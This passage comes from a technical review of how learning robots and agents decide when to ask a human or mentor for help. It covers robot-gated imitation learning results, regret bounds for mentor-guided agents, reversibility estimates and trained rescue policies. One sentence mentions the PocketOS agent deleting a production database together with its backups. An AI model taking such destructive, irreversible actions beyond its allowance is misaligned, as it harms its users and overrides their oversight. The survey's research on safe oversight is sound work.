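| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Removing either signal reduced the robot's success without help to 49 of 100 attempts. ThriftyDAgger called the person less often than SafeDAgger, but each intervention lasted longer, and the person took 43.6 actions per successful attempt, compared with 19.8 under SafeDAgger. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger saves the person time only if each intervention's switching delay is longer than about eight actions.

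A real surgical robot then learned to route a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger used 1.42 interventions per successful attempt, and HG-DAgger used 1.55. The robot later succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials after training with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger. With help available, it succeeded every time with either method. In a simulated block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 52 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger in 56.

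The training records are less favourable to robot-gating. Across the three tasks, 21 of 227 training attempts under ThriftyDAgger failed even though a person was available to help, compared with 1 of 228 when the person watched and decided when to step in. Failure only meant running out of time, but the robot evidently sometimes called too late or not at all.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. Between calls, the participants played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work that needs concentration. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times on average, the robots completed 9.2 tasks and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best robot-gated method, the figures were 10 interventions, 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three robots and could not play, yet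 the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. People who watch one robot closely may catch nearly all its failures, but they seem unable to do this for three robots at once.

Even so, participants using ThriftyDAgger spent 365 of 626 seconds steering a robot. At that rate, about five robots would occupy one person completely. Robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. This was safe because a simulated arm can stand still, but a car in traffic could not wait that way.

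### Help that does not come from a person

Robots take up less human time if an automated system can handle most of their calls for help. UniIntervene++, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, chooses between three ways of controlling a robot arm while the arm is learning. It can leave control with the robot's policy, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a preset routine, such as opening the gripper and grasping again.

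The system learns a value for each option and picks the highest. After an option has run, its score is

task reward − cost of the help used − cost of the time taken.

Because each option runs only for a limited time before the system chooses again, the same comparison determines when to intervene, which correction to make and when to hand back control. The system also regularly tests the arm without help and checks how far it gets along the demonstrated path. It lengthens the next test after several passes in a row and shortens it if the arm strays too far from the path. The score has no separate term for damage, so the person on standby has to prevent it.

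Lin and colleagues tested the method on transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They compared it with HIL-SERL, which relies on an operator for all corrections; AutoSERL, which derives automatic corrections from one demonstration; and the original UniIntervene, which uses corrections it learned beforehand. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

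| Method | Success rate after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene++ had the highest success rate on every task except wiping the whiteboard, where its predecessor did slightly better. Its longest training run, on the ring task, took 131 minutes, and a person steered for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate for the same task, a person would have steered for 51 of the 131 minutes.

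That greatly reduces how much people steer the robot, but not necessarily how much attention they must give it. Someone who has to stop the arm before it does damage must be watching it, and most takeovers came early in training, when the robot's own policy could still lead it into unsafe states. The robot also relied on automatic corrections, which together with people controlled 56% of the steps. In tests on the ring and the towel, removing the preset routines reduced success to zero. Preparing such routines presumably takes human work that the 0.77% does not include.

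Having the options mattered more than learning when to use each one. When Lin and colleagues replaced the learned choice with fixed probabilities, the success rate fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on the towel task. But the learned choice let the robot become more independent. On the ring task, its own policy was in control 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

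### How well the signals track danger

Hoque and colleagues' risk signal estimates whether a robot will finish its task, not what happens if it fails. The signal is meant to catch familiar actions that need precision, such as moving a utensil towards someone's mouth to feed them. Suppose a feeding robot delivers the food 99 times in 100 and injures the person the other time. Its risk score is about 0.01, lower than that of a robot that drops half its rings on a table. The score can also be low when the robot does harm while succeeding, for instance by pushing something fragile out of the way to reach its goal.

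A robot may also call a person when little is at risk. If a towel-folding robot meets an unfamiliar pattern, its networks may disagree about how to fold the towel, so it calls for help even though the worst likely outcome is a badly folded towel. A low chance of success can also be harmless. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *UniIntervene* that a robot often passes through states of low predicted value while it aligns a part or adjusts its grip, so their system intervenes only when progress has stalled or reversed for some time. They conclude that slow, unproductive exploration, rather than catastrophic failure, is the main burden of training real robots with human help. A system built to reduce that burden can save a great deal of labour without getting better at recognising danger.

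Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show both errors in a driving simulator. They used disagreement between networks, the same kind of measure as ThriftyDAgger's novelty signal. It gave no warning when the car in front suddenly turned right, but it triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent could already handle. These two moments were selected, so they do not show how common the errors are.

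Cai and colleagues also compared ThriftyDAgger with their own method, which learns to predict where the agent's action will differ from an expert's. After 2,000 steps with the expert, agents trained by their method completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's. The expert was involved in a similar share of training steps (24% and 21%, respectively), which suggests that the new method chose better moments to ask. However, the experts were trained neural networks, and people may be less consistent. Disagreement with an expert also doesn't always mean danger, since a gripper crossing empty space can safely take a different path from the person's.

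In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) found that ThriftyDAgger, when used on real robots, often called for help during runs that were going well. Their alternative uses a general-purpose model to estimate from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot calls for help when this estimate drops sharply or stops rising. After two rounds of corrections, robots trained this way did better than those trained with ThriftyDAgger on three of four tasks. For example, they stacked blocks in 80% of trials, compared with 55%. But the method reacts only once something has started to go wrong, such as after the robot has dropped a glass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use where the risk is high or failures are hard to recover from.

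ThriftyDAgger's risk signal can give earlier warning, but it has to be trained on examples of failure. In the ring task, the researchers had the robot make ten attempts without help after every 2,000 steps and used the results to train the risk estimate. Failure does little harm when it only leaves a ring on the table. A feeding robot would have to make those attempts in simulation or with a dummy, and the estimate's accuracy would be limited by how closely these matched feeding a real person.

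*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares two rules for when a robot should raise an alarm, based on how unfamiliar its observations are and how uncertain its actions are. Requiring both signals to be high avoided many false alarms in unfamiliar but successful runs and still predicted 91% of failures. The paper suggests raising the alarm when either signal is high if a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment, because this catches more failures and catches them sooner, though it also causes more false alarms. Neither rule helps when the robot is confident about a harmful action in familiar surroundings, because both signals stay low.

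## What can be proved about an agent that asks a mentor for help

The robots that called a person in unfamiliar situations did well in tests, but tests cannot rule out a disaster in a situation nobody tried. Several researchers have therefore looked for proofs, which can rule one out if their assumptions hold. They study mathematical models in which an agent can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in its place. They want to know how often the agent must ask to be about as safe as the mentor, and whether it can ask less often as it learns.

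### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to a place where every later reward is high and the other to a place where every later reward is low, and the agent can't leave either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can't learn which action to take by trial and error, because its first choice is permanent.

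Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar example to show that no algorithm can solve the problem without help. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. An algorithm with no prior knowledge must make its first choice the same way in both worlds, so it will do badly in at least one.

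An agent's regret is the total reward that some reference policy, usually the best possible one, would earn on average, minus what the agent earns. Learning theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent in Kosoy's trap loses 1 at every step, so its regret after T steps is about T and its average loss does not shrink towards zero.

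Ordinary guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some, like the one for R-max, assume that it can get from any state to any other. Others assume that it returns to its starting point after each attempt. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets that standard because no agent could do better there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet it in a wide enough range of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

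### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this forgiving standard is dangerous to aim for. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any world a computer could simulate, its prospects eventually become as good as the best available from its current position. In a dangerous world, such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated means that it no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which in the real world would mean it can't do much at all.

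To see why, suppose the agent has tried some risky action ten times and will never try it again. There is a conceivable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the eleventh attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, the agent has to make the eleventh attempt. The same argument applies to the twelfth attempt and every later one, so the agent never stops trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

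The proof assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

The theorem doesn't specify how soon the disaster comes, and it applies only to agents that meet this definition of optimality. An agent that weighs what it might gain from exploring against what it might lose can sensibly stop. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives either 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. It is worth trying the second action once at the start. After it has failed at step 100, a later reward is so unlikely that the expected loss from further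 attempts exceeds the expected gain, though an agent that stops may miss something good.

### Letting the mentor explore

A mentor who knows the way can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by answering one question, but the agent still needs a rule for when to ask. Cohen and colleagues proposed one for an agent they named Mentee. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control falls towards zero, while its expected performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

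Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 squares, some of which held traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is safe only in how it explores. When it acts alone, it maximises the reward it expects and can still run into a danger it underestimates.

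Kosoy's agent follows a stricter rule. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the world and about its mentor, and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise it lets the mentor choose. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never steps into a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. If the mentor has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret relative to the best possible policy is sublinear, even if the mentor is mediocre. This was the first such bound for worlds with traps, but it covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

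*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent cautious about its own plans as well. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If it is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause an event of a given class unless the mentor has caused one first. The designers don't have to define the events they fear, which would be very valuable if the agent could be run. But it has to maintain beliefs over a huge range of possible worlds, and the calculation is intractable in general.

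A mentor chooses an action for the agent, whereas the person who blocked the Atari agent's moves judged actions the agent had chosen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer blocking where people can recognise dangerous actions, since it interferes less with a good agent. But in a complex setting, a person might not recognise a long and unfamiliar series of actions as dangerous, even though they would never carry it out themselves. Saunders's argument that checking an action is easier than choosing one would not support blocking in that case.

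### The chance of getting through a whole run

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses a model that does not rely on Bayesian beliefs about the world. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a self-driving car crash or a serious medical error. At each step t, the agent receives an input x that describes its situation. It either chooses an action y itself, or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff, μₜ(x, y), is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

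The probability of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks therefore add up quickly. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 steps without one. For a 99% chance, the risk at each step could be only about one in 100,000. For the same reason, a guarantee that the average risk per step falls towards zero is not enough. If the average falls from 1% over 10,000 steps to 0.1% over a million, catastrophe is still practically certain.

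Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, who would face the same inputs:

regret = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs).

The logarithms matter when the mentor is imperfect. A mentor who is 99.9% safe at each step has about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. If regret were the difference between the mentor's chance and the agent's, it would be almost zero even for an agent that always failed.

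The designers want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. They also want the number of questions to be sublinear in T, so that the agent asks on an ever smaller share of steps as T grows. The total regret can shrink as T grows because the designers make the agent more careful when it is going to run for longer.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

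|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, each described by n numbers. In words, if the agent does at x what the mentor did at x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice at x would give by at most L times the distance. For example, if a doctor decided that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray was safe to ignore, then a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe to ignore too. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, the difference is at most 0.01.

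### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues proved that if an algorithm asks a number of questions that is sublinear in T, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero in the worst case as T grows. This holds even with local generalisation and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

The proof uses a world that is hard to learn. The inputs are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't learn which from the mentor's choices in other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it is as bad as local generalisation allows. In sections it has not asked about, the agent can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time.

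There must be too many sections for the agent to ask about all of them, but not so many that each is too narrow for the wrong action to be very dangerous. Plaut and colleagues use √(QT) sections, where Q is the expected number of questions and T is the number of steps. For a million steps and 1,000 questions, that makes about 31,600 sections, and the agent can ask questions in at most about 3% of them. With L = 1, the average wrong guess carries a risk of about one in 126,000, but the agent makes almost half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

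This world is unusually unhelpful, because the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern. A doctor's decisions about spots on X-rays presumably do.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

The positive result assumes the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is not too complex. Suppose the mentor is a doctor who treats every spot above a certain size and ignores the rest. The agent knows there is a cut-off but not what it is, so the class contains one policy for each possible cut-off.

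One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The cut-off class has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off treats the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger. In the world built for the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T increases.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that they can't be concentrated in a very small region. Without this condition, an adversary could keep presenting spots of exactly the sizes the agent was unsure about, so the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension. If this dimension is d, a learner that is told the right action after every guess can limit its mistakes to d, whatever the inputs. The cut-off class has a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension,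 so the agent could learn the doctor's rule from smooth inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover inputs that an adversary chooses.

For a choice between two actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy recommends.
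3. It finds the most similar stored case in which the mentor took that same action. If even this case is too different, or there is none, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new case.
4. If the case is similar enough, it takes the recommended action without waiting for approval.
5. On a random sample of steps, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.

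The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, where a mistake is any action that differs from the mentor's, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit how much harm each mistake can do. If the agent wrongly ignores a spot, it has already seen the doctor ignore a similar one, so by local generalisation the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two. This bound would not be guaranteed for an agent that looked for any similar spot, including those the doctor had treated.

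Plaut and colleagues proved that with this algorithm, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as T grows. They also proved that the guarantee fails without local generalisation, even when the inputs are smooth and the class has a finite VC dimension.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that have to earn reward in a world where their actions determine which states they reach. Its first version, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), already contained the main idea, that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The published proof has three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier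 problem into one for a harder problem.

We can illustrate the size of the bounds with a run of a million steps, where a single number describes each state (n = 1), L = 1, and the policy class has a Littlestone dimension of 1.

The first reduction starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that is told the right action after every guess. In this example, it makes at most one mistake. The agent can't ask the mentor at every step, so it runs the algorithm only on a random sample of about 32,000 of the million steps. This multiplies the expected number of mistakes by at most a million divided by 32,000, or about 32.

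The second reduction has the agent also ask the mentor about unfamiliar states. In this example, it asks when the nearest relevant case is more than 0.001 away. Each of the 32 or so mistakes then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.032.

The third reduction turns this into a bound on lost reward. The agent can earn at most 1 per step, so it can lose at most a million from a wrong turn, and an added risk of 0.032 reduces its reward by at most about 32,000 on average. Plaut and colleagues prove this by splitting the regret into two parts. One part is what the agent loses by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the other is what it loses by acting worse than the mentor in the states it does reach. The first part is harder to limit because it includes ending up in Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven.

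An agent can avoid catastrophe and still get low payoffs. For example, a robot that never moves might be perfectly safe. The proof works because the agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour must satisfy the safety guarantee for every payoff function that local generalisation allows. For any set of states, one of these functions treats failing to reach that set as the catastrophe, so the agent must reach good states nearly as often as the mentor does.

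### How the bounds grow with the number of dimensions

In the final theorem, the bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions both contain the term T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both bounds are sublinear in T because the exponent is always below 1, but the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The table leaves out the factors that multiply this term.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Term for a million steps | Steps needed before the term falls to 1% of T |
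|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^44 |

At a billion steps per second, 10^44 steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The earlier paper's bound on questions was even looser, with an exponent of (4n+1)/(4n+2). Over a million steps, that gives 100,000 questions at n = 1 and about 720,000 at n = 10.

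The omitted factors make both bounds even looser. The bound on lost reward includes L and, for smooth inputs, the VC dimension times log T. For a million steps, log T is about 14, so at n = 10 the bound is around 7 million even if L and the VC dimension are both 1. The agent could earn at most a million, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound on questions includes the greatest distance between the states the agent visits, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2, the factor is 1,024 at n = 10.

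These are upper limits, and an agent might do much better in practice. The limits are high mainly because the agent has to cover a large space of possible situations. An older bound for worlds with infinitely many states, in which every mistake is recoverable, has the same exponent, so allowing irreversible mistakes does not make the exponent worse, provided there is a mentor. Plaut and colleagues expect that the agent would need to ask far fewer questions if it began with a set of recorded examples, since it would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

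An agent can also deal with irreversible actions by knowing something about the world in advance. For a world with finitely many states, *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents methods that need no mentor but require the agent to know which states each action can lead to. In Heaven or Hell, the agent would then know that neither choice can be undone, but not which one is good.

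### What the mentor has to do, and what the agent has to know

In these proofs, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, no matter how many questions it has already received. The proofs therefore don't cover what the agent should do while waiting, and an agent that cannot safely pause would still need a fallback action from another source.

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor, so the agent may run any risk that the mentor runs. They argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". Their model also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, taking the same action whenever the same state comes up, so it doesn't cover a tired reviewer who approves in the evening what they refused in the morning. In the model, the agent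 also cannot learn from bad experiences that it survives, as people do after food poisoning.

It is hard to say when the agent would know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. A narrow class is easier to learn but may leave out the mentor's policy, and then the proof doesn't apply. A broad class takes more questions to the mentor and a great deal of computing, since the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on its list. With n = 1, a million steps and a VC dimension of only 2, the earlier paper's upper bound on the length of that list is about 170 billion policies. Both papers express hope of avoiding such lists, and the later one says that its algorithm is not ready for practical use.

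Sorting risky actions from safe ones depends most on the assumption that similar inputs are similarly dangerous. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the inputs are encoded, but it must measure exactly how far a new state is from the stored ones. Suppose a command to delete a test database and one to delete the production database differ by a single word, and the encoding puts them 0.01 apart. If the mentor would approve the first but approving the second would be ruinous, L must be at least 100, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L. A better encoding would put the two commands far apart, but whoever built it would already have to know which differences matter.

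Practical novelty signals, such as the disagreement between neural networks that prompted the robots to call for help, could stand in for this distance. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalisation. For a language model, an obvious choice is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers such models use to represent text. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings in a related problem, where an agent labels queries one at a time and either calls a costly expert or guesses without finding out whether it was right. But embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers. With n = 768, a common size, the term in Plaut and colleagues' bound on questions is about 991,000 for a million steps.

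## Falling back on a safe default: a rescue policy and adjustable caution

Real reviewers take time to answer, unlike the mentors in the proofs. An agent needs something safe to do while it waits, and it needs to know which actions it can take without asking. The two problems are connected, because an agent that can always get back to safety can try many things without asking.

### When stopping is not safe

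A program that edits text files can wait safely by doing nothing, but a quadcopter that does nothing, with its rotors off, falls. Ignoring air resistance, it takes about 4.5 seconds to fall 100 metres and about 0.6 seconds to fall 2 metres. Bounded exploration depends on a rescue, and only the longer fall might leave time for one.

Hovering is a better fallback action for a helicopter, but it takes constant control, and a helicopter that is already falling fast may hit the ground before it can hover. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), the switch to hovering therefore depends on speed as well as height, and the limits on both must leave enough room for the manoeuvre.

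Some tasks have almost no such room. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly. Once the gripper opens, no rescue policy can help. The robot can wait safely while holding the cup, so it has to ask any question before letting go.

Even a coding agent cannot always pause safely. If it takes a website offline for an update and then stops to ask for approval, the site stays down until someone answers. The agent would do better to ask before it starts, or to put the old version back online before it pauses.

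### Reversibility as a test for acting alone

An action is reversible if the agent can return to its previous state. If returning is easy, a mistake does little more than delay the agent. This suggests that the agent should take reversible actions on its own and ask before taking any others. Based on Anthropic's rough count of its own models' actions, an agent following this rule would ask about fewer than one action in a hundred.

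The agent still has to tell which actions are reversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to estimate this from the order in which states occur. Suppose an action leads from state s to state s′. The estimate is

ψ = (pairs in which s′ comes after s) / (all pairs of s and s′, in either order).

If ψ is close to 1, the agent has practically never seen s again after s′, so the action is probably irreversible. If ψ is about 0.5, the two states occur in either order about equally often, so the action is probably reversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. The broken glass always comes after the whole one, but the ball bounces back up, so it is on the floor before it is at table height about as often as after.

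Most situations never recur exactly, so the researchers trained a neural network instead of counting. They took pairs of moments close together in recordings of the agent, shuffled each pair and trained the network to restore the order. The recordings already show the correct order, so nobody has to label the data. If the network's confidence in the order exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the step as irreversible.

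The system can then subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward when it takes an irreversible action, or reject the action and make the agent choose again. In Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, rejection with a well-chosen threshold allowed an agent that proposed random moves to keep the pole up for all 50,000 steps of the test, while standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000.

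In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, a ban on irreversible actions would not work. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one, for instance when a target lies against a wall. An agent that was only penalized for irreversible actions solved virtually all levels. It is also hard to see which actions are reversible. In one position, a box against a wall looked stuck, but the player could undo the push with 17 further actions.

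The order of states reflects what the agent has done, not what it could do. If an agent opens doors and never closes them, opening a door will look irreversible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that the network can also make the more dangerous error of classing an irreversible action as reversible, particularly where the agent behaves almost the same way every time. Their alternative is to count actual returns. After the agent takes an action, it has K steps to get back to where it was. The system records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it does not, and updates its estimate Φ of the action's reversibility:

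new Φ = (1 − c) × old Φ + c × y,

where c is a small number. If c is 0.1 and Φ is 0.5, a return raises Φ to 0.55 and a failure to return lowers it to 0.45. But the agent has to take an irreversible action, probably several times, before its Φ becomes low.

Sorstkins and colleagues also added an undo, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a small world with a cliff, the whole method reduced falls by more than 99.8%, and tests with parts removed showed that the undo was the critical part. Because the program undoes an action only after its outcome is known, the method works in a simulator, which can restore any earlier state, but can't rescue a robot that has driven off a real cliff.

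Backups and saved versions can often undo what an agent does in software. But a deletion is reversible only if the backup survives, and the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database. Backups also can't undo someone reading a confidential message. And an action can be reversible for the agent but not for others. A hospital can switch its network back on after ten minutes, but a patient may have been harmed in the meantime.

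### A rescue policy trained in advance

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, trained a rescue policy for machines that cannot simply stop. Their agent has a safety policy, which only brings the machine back to a stable state, and an exploring policy, which learns to reach target positions. The researchers compare this to hiking, where people can cross unknown ground at little risk because the skill of not falling works almost anywhere.

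The simulated tests of the method used a cart balancing a pole and a Skydio X2 drone. For the cart, a mistake is leaving its track or letting the pole tilt too far. For the drone, it is tilting too far or leaving a box 6 metres wide that extends from 1 to 4 metres above the ground. In both cases, a mistake soon follows if the agent does nothing.

The researchers first trained the safety policy for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone, in a simulator that could start it in any position. The policy received a reward of 1 for each step in a stable region and 0 elsewhere. They then froze it and began training the exploring policy.

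To decide which policy should act, the agent estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to return to the stable region. It can calculate this from the reward the safety policy expects. If the machine takes T steps to become stable and then stays stable, the total reward is

V = γᵀ / (1 − γ), so T = log((1 − γ)V) / log γ,

where γ (gamma) is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an expected total of 74 means about 30 steps, and a total of 50 means about 69. To be cautious, the agent uses the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes.

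This estimate is least reliable just after a fall becomes inevitable, which is where it matters most. The true number of steps there is infinite, but a neural network's output changes gradually, so the estimate may still be low. The researchers therefore trained more networks to predict how close the machine will come to a mistake during the rescue. If they predict that it will come too close, the agent sets the risk to its maximum, regardless of the estimated time.

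At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Both policies propose an action.
2. The agent estimates how long a rescue would take if the safety policy started now. If the estimate is above an upper threshold, the safety policy takes control or keeps it.
3. If the safety policy already has control, the agent also estimates how long a rescue would take after one exploratory action. It returns control to the exploring policy only if this estimate is at or below a lower threshold.
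4. The policy in control carries out its action.

Suppose the thresholds are 70 and 30 steps. If the estimates on successive steps are 45, 62 and 74, the safety policy takes over at 74 and keeps control until the estimate falls to 30. The gap between the thresholds is meant to limit switching back and forth, like ThriftyDAgger's stricter test for returning control. One weakness is that while the exploring policy has control, the agent checks only whether a rescue is still quick at that moment, not what the proposed action would do, so the upper threshold has to leave room for a bad next move.

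The researchers trained 12 agents on the cart for 500,000 steps each and nine on the drone for a million steps each. The worst cart run had 27 mistakes, the worst drone run had 7, and some runs had none. Agents without a safety policy made far more mistakes, but on the cart they reached about 98% of their targets, compared with 70% for the protected agents. Some targets were near the end of the track, where the safety policy kept the cart from going. On the drone, the success rates were almost the same.

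The thresholds mattered a great deal. On the cart, setting both to 30 prevented all mistakes in every run, but the agent reached few targets; it reached more with both at 70, but made many mistakes. Setting one to 70 and the other to 30 was the best compromise. On the drone, equal thresholds were safest, and a gap between them made the flight less stable. Designers therefore have to find the right values by trial, which is safe only in simulation.

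With thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control. The agent had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks that estimate the rescue time disagreed strongly just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such states. The exploring policy is trained for a different goal, so it takes the machine into states the safety policy rarely visited in training. The same distribution shift caused the Blocker to fail in Road Runner. Training quality also varied by chance. One of the four safety policies trained for the cart prevented every mistake in all three of its runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest that the agent could switch when its networks disagree, and that the safety policy could keep learning during exploration.

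People can also decide when the rescue should start. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), one of the researchers watched 100 quadcopter flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, for example because the quadcopter flew through a ladder instead of around it. The system learned from these flags which states should trigger a backup safety mode. This is useful when a danger is easier to recognise than to define, but the trigger then depends on one person's judgement of what is unsafe.

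### When every action looks too risky

An agent without a trained rescue policy can fall back on whichever action it estimates is safest. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with an agent that had to cross a narrow bridge in a grid of 400 squares. The agent could see dangerous squares up to two steps away, and 4% of its moves slipped in a random direction.

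For each action, the agent estimates the probability of entering a dangerous square within the next two steps and adds a margin for its own uncertainty:

counted risk = estimate + √(V × C / (1 − C)),

where V is the variance of its belief about the risk and C is the confidence it requires. For example, with an estimate of 2%, a standard deviation of 2% (so V = 0.0004) and C = 0.8, the counted risk is 6%. C falls as the agent revisits a state, which allows it to try more. The agent only considers actions whose counted risk is within a fixed limit. If there are none, it enters a "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

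The researchers varied the limit and the agent's initial belief about slipping. The table gives averages over ten agents that could move in four directions or stay put.

| Initial knowledge of slipping | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Entered a dangerous square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
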